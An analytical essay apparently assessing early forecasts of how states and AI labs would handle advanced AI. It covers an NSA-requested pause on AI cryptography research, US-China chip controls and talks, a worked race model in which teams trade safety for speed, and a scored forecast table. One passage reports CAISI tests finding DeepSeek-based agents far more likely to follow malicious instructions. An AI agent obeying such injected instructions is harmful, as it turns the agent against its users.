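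That is Bostrom's argument about racing, and it may be sincere, but a company guarding trade secrets would say the same thing. Anthropic did let an outside group, METR, see the evidence and publish a conclusion, which is more than ordinary trade secrecy would allow and resembles the selective disclosure Bostrom discussed. Other researchers still cannot check METR's finding, which bears directly on how close an intelligence explosion might be.

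### What the labs found in cryptography

Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems, which experts chose because they should also resist quantum computers.

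In July 2026 a lab could still publish an attack on a cryptographic scheme without much fuss. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On his blog, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing could hardly be better because the world was already choosing new cryptographic schemes and needed them tested.

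Meanwhile, the labs were privately telling the government about more serious results. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The public got a hint of this progress in October, when OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that some of the world's best-known cryptographers were worried.

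The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and wanted them to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. One fear among intelligence officials, VandeHei wrote, was that China could steal the results from the labs, which are responsible for their own security.

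On November 30, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (2026). Two days later, the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography.

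Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on December 5 that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, and planned to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027.

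### Whether the labs paused

The statement did not announce a pause. A day later, Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that all three labs had paused at the NSA's request. Geo News carried the story as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

| Lab | What sources reported | What the lab said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In a holding pattern since October, according to one source | It had restricted access to the findings; it did not mention a pause |
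| OpenAI | Paused at the NSA's request; Chen told staff to stop | The same joint statement; Altman said the government was right to make such decisions |
| Google | Work almost at a standstill since November | No response to Reuters |

VandeHei wrote on the same day that it was unclear whether all the labs had paused. Accounts of the timing differ. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, dated the order to the week of the NSA's public warning. But he also wrote that Anthropic had stopped in October, so the later date is probably a mistake. Anthropic published new papers on lattice cryptography, a leading type of post-quantum code, on November 30. It may have finished that research before the pause, or the pause may never have covered it.

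The accounts are consistent if the labs stopped most of the work and let a few people continue under NSA supervision. A company could then truthfully say that it had restricted access, without using the word "pause". The evidence so far makes a substantial slowdown at all three labs likely, but it doesn't prove a complete stop.

Reuters reported that the NSA was considering going further, with rules that would require people in the AI industry to hold government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users could do, and let the agency see any significant finding first. It was unclear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

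The NSA's reviews of unreleased models and the Fable 5 order controlled what left the lab. Now the NSA had gone further and was influencing which questions a private company investigated. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, accused the government of "nationalising" the research. Ownership had not changed, but the labs' openness with the government about a capability had shown it where to intervene, much as Bostrom had described.

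### Earlier attempts to restrain cryptographers

The NSA had tried to restrain private cryptography before. In 1976 and 1977, researchers at Stanford and MIT published the ideas behind public-key cryptography. In July 1977, an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the IEEE, a professional society, warning that presenting such work at an international conference could break arms export law. He wrote as a private citizen, and the agency denied having prompted the letter. That October, the Stanford professor Martin Hellman followed a university lawyer's advice and presented his students' papers himself, so that he would bear the legal risk instead of them.

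In 1978 the government used patent law to place a secrecy order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after a public outcry. Justice Department lawyers concluded the same year that requiring a license to publish cryptographic research would violate the First Amendment.

The NSA then turned to persuasion. Its director, Bobby Inman, met university representatives. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a trial in which authors would voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some authors took part, and the agency seldom asked for changes. Others ignored the scheme, and open cryptography grew into an international field with its own conferences.

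Academics are a poor comparison for the labs of 2026. They worked with pencils and modest computers at many universities, and their careers depended on publishing. In 2026 the NSA needed to persuade only three companies, all of which wanted its goodwill. In the 1970s the agency mainly feared that foreigners would learn to protect their messages, while in 2026 it feared attacks on codes Americans already used. The earlier scheme applied to finished papers, whereas the later request applied to the research itself.

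Two corporate cases are closer parallels. In 1974 IBM researchers who were designing a national encryption standard discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the technique secret for about 16 years, until academics rediscovered it around 1990. In 1989 Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed not to publish a paper on new ciphers after the NSA objected, but a reviewer passed on a copy that soon appeared online.

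IBM's experience suggests that companies can keep such a secret when few others are looking. Many more people were looking in 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each found weaknesses independently. A lab with a similar model could repeat the discovery in far less than 16 years.

### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure and opposes slowing research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argued that people can trust a code only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. She added that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs, so a pause may let an adversary find a weakness first. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without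 such an interest share her view. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in their joint statement, politely signaling their doubts about the NSA's approach.

The government has a stronger case than Soghoian suggests when he says there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math." A delay can be useful even if the secret eventually gets out, because organizations need years to replace their encryption. Some damage is also permanent, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a method, and new codes can't protect messages already recorded. Spies could also steal any finished attack from a lab, and labs are not hard to steal from. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, and in January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for taking AI secrets to benefit China. Early warnings about espionage were therefore correct,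 though anyone familiar with the history of industrial spying could have made them.

Both sides can be right about different kinds of work. Defenders need to know which codes are weak and roughly how soon they could fail, to decide what to replace first. They have less need for a complete, efficient attack. A rule that let labs measure weaknesses but restricted the last steps toward such an attack would keep much of the benefit Goldwasser describes, although researchers often cannot tell in advance which result will be the last step.

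The size of the setback from the pause is also uncertain. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months and compared this with China's estimated 90-day lag. But the 90 days refer to AI models in general, which the labs had not stopped improving, so China could catch up in codebreaking and still be behind in everything else.

Another reason for caution about giving the NSA first access is that the agency also breaks foreign codes, so it could have a motive to leave a weakness unfixed. Soghoian told Reuters that one never knows "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots", a remark Wheatley also quoted. In this case the agency did warn the public within months, sooner than the companies had expected.

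The prediction that states would make AI research secret has been borne out in part. The US government asked for secrecy in one narrow field and got it, but it has not openly classified any of the labs' findings. Under the presidential order that governs classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or has commissioned. A company's independent mathematics does not obviously qualify, but the work of a small team that works closely with the NSA might, especially under a contract. If the clearance rules take effect, part of the labs' research will be a state secret in practice, and the verdict for that field will change to borne out.

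## Whether states would race, and how China treats its labs

American officials wanted few people to know about the labs' codebreaking results, partly because they feared China would steal them. The early writers expected fear of a foreign rival to shape much of what governments did about advanced AI, making states hurry and keeping them from banning dangerous research or agreeing on limits. They wrote much less about how a rival such as China would treat its own labs.

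### Why the early writers expected a race

Shulman and Armstrong thought an AI arms race could be "winner-take-all", because a lead of a few months might be decisive. They also thought nuclear history was a poor guide to how leaders would treat the danger. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a test might set the atmosphere on fire, but their calculations made this look extremely unlikely, so leaders never had to decide whether a decisive weapon was worth a serious risk to everyone, as they might with AI. The winner would get most of the benefits while the whole world shared the risk of an accident, so each state would accept more danger than the states would choose together.

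On this view, states had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to enforce. Other countries can punish a state that breaks a nuclear treaty, but a state that secretly started an intelligence explosion might become too strong to punish.

The cadets and staff whom Chalmers met at West Point expected that the United States would not hold back, because somebody else would then get there first. Chalmers thought an arms race might begin once people understood the stakes, and he gave Chinese AI as his example of the greater danger. The West Point forecast has held so far. Washington has restricted particular models, but it has not tried to stop companies from building AI more capable than people. Trump has also given the West Point reason. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports him as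 saying that the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China. The forecast has no end date, however, and a later ban would overturn it.

McGinnis argued that a treaty to give up advanced AI, or even just AI weapons, was a "nonstarter" because nobody could verify it. He wrote that a nuclear bomb needs large facilities and the resources of a state, while AI research "can be done in a garage". He doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik quoted McGinnis and called a race between the United States and China "one reasonable possibility", a prediction too vague to score.

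### The 2013 race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this reasoning into a short mathematical model. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

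c − s

and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is small, the teams are nearly equal in capability and the one that takes the most risk wins.

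The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the cut gains it εse/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

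s = µ/(en)

If µ is en or more, every team chooses complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can afford more precautions than weak ones, and the equilibrium is

s = c/(en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everything, only the leader's margin over the second team matters. Call it Δ. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the second team to gamble, which gives

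s = Δ/e

again up to a maximum of 1.

With two bitter rivals (n = 2, e = 1) and µ = 2, teams with no information choose a safety level of s = 2/2 = 1, so there is no risk. If each team knows only its own capability, s = c/2. The more capable team has an average capability of 4/3, so its average safety is 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its margin over the other team, up to 1. That margin is below 1 in three races out of four, and averaging over all margins gives a risk of 5/12, or about 42 percent.

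| Risk of disaster when µ = 2 | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As expected, less enmity and fewer teams make these races safer. More surprisingly, knowledge makes them more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to take risks. In the model, ignorance is never worse than public or private information, although public information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low.

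The formulas also imply that in both of the informed races, the extra risk the teams take doesn't change who wins. The most capable team wins, just as it would have if everyone had taken full precautions.

An authority that could force every team to take full precautions (s = 1) would therefore remove the danger without changing the winner, but the model includes no government above the teams. This is reasonable if the teams are states, because there is no world government, but it is a serious omission if they are companies. In 2026 two governments each had authority over several labs and could test their AI models, buy their products or cut off their chips. Each could impose precautions on its own labs but not on the other country's, so the governments themselves faced a version of the teams' problem.

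The teams in the model also cannot hold one another back, as the United States has tried to do by restricting chips. The public-information formula gives a rough idea of what might happen if they could. With a margin of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.6. If export controls widen the margin to 0.5 without changing enmity, the leader chooses complete safety, s = 1. If the controls also raise enmity to 1, s falls to 0.5, lower than the original 0.6. Whether holding a rival back makes a race safer depends on how much hostility it causes and on whether the leader spends its extra time on safety.

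Armstrong and colleagues presented the model as a simplification, and it also leaves out ordinary business. Labs sell products, and a lab whose AI systems misbehave can lose customers long before anyone builds a superintelligence. That gives companies a reason to be careful that the teams in the model don't have.

### Chips as the main weapon

Washington has competed with Beijing mostly by limiting the chips that Chinese companies can use, and it has changed its mind several times.

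| Date | What Washington did | Chinese access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licenses to sell China the most powerful AI chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Extended the limits to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Required a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China | Tighter |
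| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Let H20 sales resume | Looser |
| January 2026 | Agreed to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote use of chips in other countries | Tighter |

The January 2026 change came with conditions. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that exporters had to certify that enough chips remained for American buyers, have a third party in the United States test the chips, and check who would use them, including remote users. On May 31 the Commerce Department reminded exporters that they still needed a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' branches abroad, a requirement that Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates to November 2023.

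Chinese labs could still rent computing power from chips they could not buy. A lab in Beijing could train a model over the internet at a data center in Malaysia owned by a Malaysian company. The November rule targets this arrangement by requiring exporters to get a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license, and that the rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies there.

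The limit is low by the standards of frontier labs. The rule rates a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the limit of 12 million equals roughly 760 of them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with about the same rating, for a total of 2.7 times the limit. A company cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked data centers.

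China is far behind in compute. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The November rule could make the shortage worse. In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all remote access to Nvidia chips.

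The best Chinese models were only about three months behind the best American ones. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, noted that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. Abiri used this to argue against the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country becomes safer by dropping its safety rules to stay ahead. A country that drops those rules gains little if its lead disappears within a year or so.

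That argument is strong in ordinary times, but Shulman and Armstrong were writing about an intelligence explosion. If one made research fifty times faster, a three-month lead would be worth twelve and a half years of normal progress. People who agree on the size of the American lead can therefore disagree widely about its value if only some of them expect an intelligence explosion soon.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

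The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting.

Trump and Xi went further in September 2026, during Xi's visit to the United States. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments put this in writing, with small differences. Berkowitz reported that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The official Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout and places the dialogue seventh of eight items.

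Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The comparison is useful because the hotline also began with few details. The two governments set it up in 1963 but did not agree on a list of nuclear incidents to report to each other until 1971. In the 2013 model, teams cut corners to win, and learning about capabilities makes this worse. The channel need not add to that danger, because a government can report an accident without revealing how capable its best AI system is.

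The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. On November 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He counted this among the main achievements of the trip (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). But Voice of America did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and the Chinese account said the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", without singling out military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military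 AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent's version would require little even if it were put in writing. Officers reviewed the targets that Maven suggested in Iran, so humans were "involved" in the strike on the school in Minab. Pentagon policy has also required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012.

Washington was tightening its chip controls in the same week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the office that administers export controls, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule. Bessent had also worked on the incident channel before the September summit, so the Treasury was restricting China's compute while he negotiated with Beijing about safety. This has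 a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles while they negotiated limits on them.

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system a country may build, so McGinnis's conclusion has held up. His main reason for it has not, because frontier training requires large numbers of chips, which inspectors could count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research, cap the number of operations in a training run, and track AI chips to check compliance.

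Such a plan would be difficult to carry out. Washington added five countries to its licensing list in November because it feared that chips sent there would end up in China, so it cannot fully track even its own exports. As researchers find more efficient methods, a dangerous model will also need fewer chips, and a fixed cap will become too loose. Restrictions on research would still face the problem McGinnis described, because people can develop ideas without a data center. He may be right that verification is hopeless in such cases, although he was wrong about the largest projects.

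Past agreements are a less technical reason for doubt. Tomasik quoted a 1986 study by Ted Greenwood, who found that no arms control agreement had ever stopped the United States from making a technological change it wanted and was able to make. If that pattern continues, there will be no AI treaty until the leading country no longer wants to go faster.

### Who is racing

Rivals are racing when each goes faster because of the other and gives up something it values to do so. The labs fit this description. They spend money they have not yet earned, rush out models in response to one another, and say that none of them can slow down alone, which is why some have asked for a binding limit on everyone.

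The governments' behavior fits the winner-take-all argument less well. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title, but within months he agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. A government that took the argument seriously would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that could help it win. China's behavior is just as hard to reconcile with the argument. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips that the US allowed, because they wanted a domestic chip industry. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices, with a target of over 70 percent adoption for some kinds of AI product by 2027.

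Both governments have treated AI as an important industry with military uses, and each wants its companies to lead. They compete directly in narrower fields, such as hacking and codebreaking. Neither has openly started a crash program to reach an intelligence explosion first. Shulman and Armstrong made their forecast conditional on states taking that possibility seriously, and it is doubtful that either did before 2026. The general expectation that states would race was partly correct. The companies are racing, while each government encourages its own companies, sometimes hinders them, and restricts the other country's supplies.

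### How Beijing steers its labs

DeepSeek, Moonshot and most of the other leading Chinese labs are private companies, and Beijing controls them mostly through permissions. They are private even though China might seem the most likely place for the takeovers that some early writers predicted for the United States. No independent court could make the Communist Party return a company to its owners, and a 2017 law obliges every organization to help with intelligence work.

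The oldest of these controls applies to releases. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and file details with the country's internet regulator before offering the Chinese public a chatbot able to influence opinion. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 such services. Under a 2024 technical standard for preparing, companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and their model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a separate list that it ought to refuse. Much of the testing concerns politics, such as whether a model encourages people to subvert the state.

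China thus required pre-release approval almost three years before Washington set up its voluntary scheme. But the Chinese rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. As in the United States, a lab could therefore use a powerful model for its own research without approval. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses losing control of AI, but it is not binding.

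Beijing also restricts travel by people who work in AI. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and to report their plans if they had to go. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. Chinese officials can do much to stop a lab's researchers from leaving without seizing the lab, while an American president would struggle to stop them even after seizing it. Bostrom's expectation that agencies would monitor capable individuals was more accurate about China than about the United States.

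Officials can also influence labs through their access to chips. According to the Financial Times in August 2025, the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. The attempt failed, and DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training but still used Huawei's to run the finished model. In November, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had begun to influence who received the output of China's top chipmaker, with priority for Huawei. After Washington relaxed its rules on Nvidia's H200 chip, Reuters reported in January 2026 that Beijing had conditionally approved purchases by DeepSeek and several larger companies. Chinese labs may therefore need approval from both governments to buy an American chip.

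The state has also bought small stakes in some companies. In 2021 a state-backed firm acquired a 1 percent stake and one of three board seats in an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and now a leading AI developer. This is closer to soft nationalization than anything the US government has done to a frontier lab.

The usual explanation for Beijing's restraint is that seizing the labs would damage them. Foreign customers would trust them less, private investors would leave, Washington would have a simple reason to blacklist them, and ambitious researchers would look for work elsewhere. Officials saw a similar reaction after they stopped the stock offering of Alibaba's sister company Ant in November 2020, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the following spring and banned profits from much of private tutoring that summer. Investors fled Chinese technology shares, and the government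 spent years trying to win them back.

That experience supports the explanation, but it also shows that Beijing will accept large losses when it considers control important enough. The state also takes over private companies, as it did in 2018 when it seized Anbang, a huge insurer that regulators thought was close to failing. As in the United States, the government takes over companies in trouble much more often than healthy ones. Steering also works well only while the labs cooperate. If officials believed that a lab was close to a decisive technology, they could take it over faster than Washington could, so nationalization remains more plausible in China than in the United States.

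### Private labs with open models

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reported that the draft would cover running restricted models on computers abroad but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. In June Washington had done the reverse with Fable 5, treating use over the internet as an export. Each government chose the rule that suited its own industry, since China wants foreigners to use its companies' services and Washington was worried about who was using Anthropic's.

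The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. It has to address open source because Chinese labs have become the main source of strong open models, whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek released R1 as an open model in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model by December 2026. DeepSeek's founder met China's premier on the day R1 came out.

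The early writers did not foresee that China's private labs would give their best models away. Chalmers used China as an example of a foreign power, and Shulman and Armstrong wrote about states in general. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), from Bostrom's institute in Oxford, came closest. It described ministries, local governments, companies and universities in China pursuing their own interests, which is a much more accurate picture of the country that produced DeepSeek. But it did not predict these releases either.

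Writers who thought about openness worried that a careless developer would use a careful one's published work. Slate Star Codex imagined a Dr. Good, who publishes his discoveries but waits to build a superintelligence until he has tested it, and a Dr. Amoral, who downloads the plans and switches the machine on. The essay's point was that open research lets the most careless person set the pace for everyone. In the story the leader shares his work, but in practice the leading companies closed their models and the companies trailing them opened theirs.

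Chinese labs had ordinary business reasons to release open models. A company in second place has fewer secrets to protect and can win users, programmers and prestige by giving its product away, as Google did with its Android phone software in 2008. Meta had used a similar strategy from 2023, when its models trailed OpenAI's. Chinese labs also lacked the chips to serve large numbers of foreign customers themselves, and customers who did not want to send data to China could run an open model locally. Anyone who knew how software companies compete could have guessed that the trailing companies would release open models, without knowing which country they would come from.

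The essay's concern still has some force. In September 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek's models and found that agents based on the most secure one were twelve times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion, but DeepSeek's models are open and outsiders can run their own tests. However, nobody can recall an open model after its release. A license requirement would let Beijing keep the next strong model in China, but it wouldn't affect copies of earlier models that people in other countries already have.

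## Which ways of reasoning worked and which errors recur

Some early writers reasoned from what a state would want. Others drew an analogy with the Manhattan Project, used equations, studied how officials had acted before, or looked at what laws and institutions allow. The table below lists eighteen forecasts about how governments and AI developers would behave, with the style of reasoning behind each. It leaves out advice, as well as forecasts that are only about technology. It also leaves out the three escape routes in Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, because they are exceptions to his confiscation forecast. One entry comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) 2013 study of past decisions, *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*

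| Forecast | Author and year | Style of reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US will not try to prevent advanced AI | West Point cadets and staff, reported by Chalmers, 2010 | What states want | Borne out so far |
| No treaty will give up advanced AI | McGinnis, 2010 | Laws and institutions | Borne out so far |
| States that take an intelligence explosion seriously will race | Shulman and Armstrong, 2011 | What states want | Borne out in part |
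| Automated weapons alone will not upset the balance between great powers | Shulman and Armstrong, 2011 | What states want | Condition not yet met |
| AI's greatest military effect will be faster research | Shulman and Armstrong, 2011 | Formal model | Condition not yet met |
| States will keep AI research secret | Several authors, from 2011 | Manhattan Project | Borne out in part |
| Racing teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities | Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 | Formal model | Condition not yet met |
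| Policy-makers may not manage AGI wisely | MIRI, 2013 | Historical case studies | Too vague to score |
| The US military will confiscate a leading private project | Tomasik, 2013 | What states want | Too vague to score |
| Governments will at least partner closely with Google | Tomasik, 2013 | What states want | Borne out |
| The US military may already be secretly ahead | Tomasik, 2013 | Manhattan Project | Too vague to score |
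| A race between the US and China is a reasonable possibility | Tomasik, 2013 | What states want | Too vague to score |
| Intelligence agencies will monitor researchers once scientists think superintelligence is near | Bostrom, 2014 | What states want | Borne out in part |
| Governments could promptly nationalize a project that makes sufficient progress | Bostrom, 2014 | What states want | Too vague to score |
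| Governments might regulate or outlaw civilian work | Bostrom, 2014 | What states want | Too vague to score |
| Governments that get serious will out-resource companies | Altman, 2015 | Manhattan Project | Contradicted, if governments are already serious |
| The military will get much of its AI from commercial developers | Allen and Chan, 2017 | Historical case studies | Borne out |
| OpenAI will publish less as safety and security concerns grow | OpenAI, 2018 | Its own plans | Borne out |

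Most of the texts mix several methods, so each forecast's label names its most important argument. Altman gave no argument for his forecast, but it assumes, as the Manhattan Project analogy does, that a determined state can outdo anyone. The counts below omit OpenAI's forecast because OpenAI was predicting its own conduct, which fits none of the five styles.

### Counting the results

Of the other seventeen forecasts, four have fully come true, three have partly come true and one has proved wrong. The remaining nine are undecided, six of them because their wording is too vague to judge.

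The record of seven successes and one failure is less impressive than it looks because the four full successes were all forecasts of little change. The United States has not banned advanced AI, no treaty forbids it, the federal government works closely with the country's largest technology companies, and the military buys technology that companies developed for other customers. All of this was largely true when the writers made their forecasts. Someone who knew nothing about intelligence explosions and expected governments to carry on as before would have scored as well on these four.

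The next table shows how many forecasts were right (fully or in part), wrong and undecided, in that order. The last two columns show the results when a scorer settles the doubtful cases for or against the writers.

| Style | As scored | Doubts settled for the writers | Doubts settled against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states want | 4 / 0 / 5 | 5 / 0 / 4 | 1 / 2 / 6 |
| Manhattan Project | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 2 | 1 / 2 / 0 |
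| Formal models | 0 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 2 |
| Historical case studies | 1 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| Laws and institutions | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| All | 7 / 1 / 9 | 8 / 0 / 9 | 3 / 4 / 10 |

The generous scorer accepts that governments are not yet serious in Altman's sense, and gives Bostrom partial credit for expecting regulation. The harsh scorer treats the remarks about confiscation, nationalization and a secret military lead as firm predictions that have failed. This scorer also withdraws credit for the forecasts about monitoring and racing, because it is doubtful whether their conditions held. The harsh scorer leaves the West Point and McGinnis forecasts open because they have no end date, and a forecast that something will never happen can't be confirmed.

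This record cannot rank the five styles, because it can shift from eight successes and no failures to three successes and four failures without any new event. The numbers are also tiny. A method that is right half the time has a one in sixteen chance of getting four out of four, and a one in two chance of getting one out of one.

The forecasts aren't independent either. Tomasik, Bostrom, Shulman and Armstrong wrote or co-wrote at least eleven of the seventeen, and they read one another's work. Statisticians often adjust for such overlap with the formula

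n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of cases and ρ is the average correlation between them. With an invented correlation of 0.3, the eight decided forecasts are worth about 2.6 independent ones (8/3.1). The outcomes are linked too, since many of them depended on who was president in 2025 and 2026.

A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim, such as the claim that a government will take over the leading labs once it knows who they are and considers their work important for national security. By 2026 the US government met both conditions and had left the labs in private hands.

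### What each style was good for

Writers who reasoned from what states want predicted the general direction of policy fairly well. The US government came to want control over the strongest models, and fear of a foreign lead discouraged a ban. These writers were much less able to predict the form that control would take, because a government can get it through a contract, a license or a takeover.

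Comparing AI to the Manhattan Project misled writers especially about funding. In 1942 the government was the only possible customer for an atomic bomb, and nobody could have funded the research by selling unfinished bombs. AI developers have paying customers for every version. The comparison works better for secrecy, since the NSA's requests about cryptography in 2026 resemble the secrecy around wartime physics.

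Formal models remain untested because they describe the last stage of a race. Even if no event ever tests them, they have so far been useful for finding possibilities that nobody would guess from the competitors' motives alone, such as the danger of knowing exactly how far ahead a rival is.

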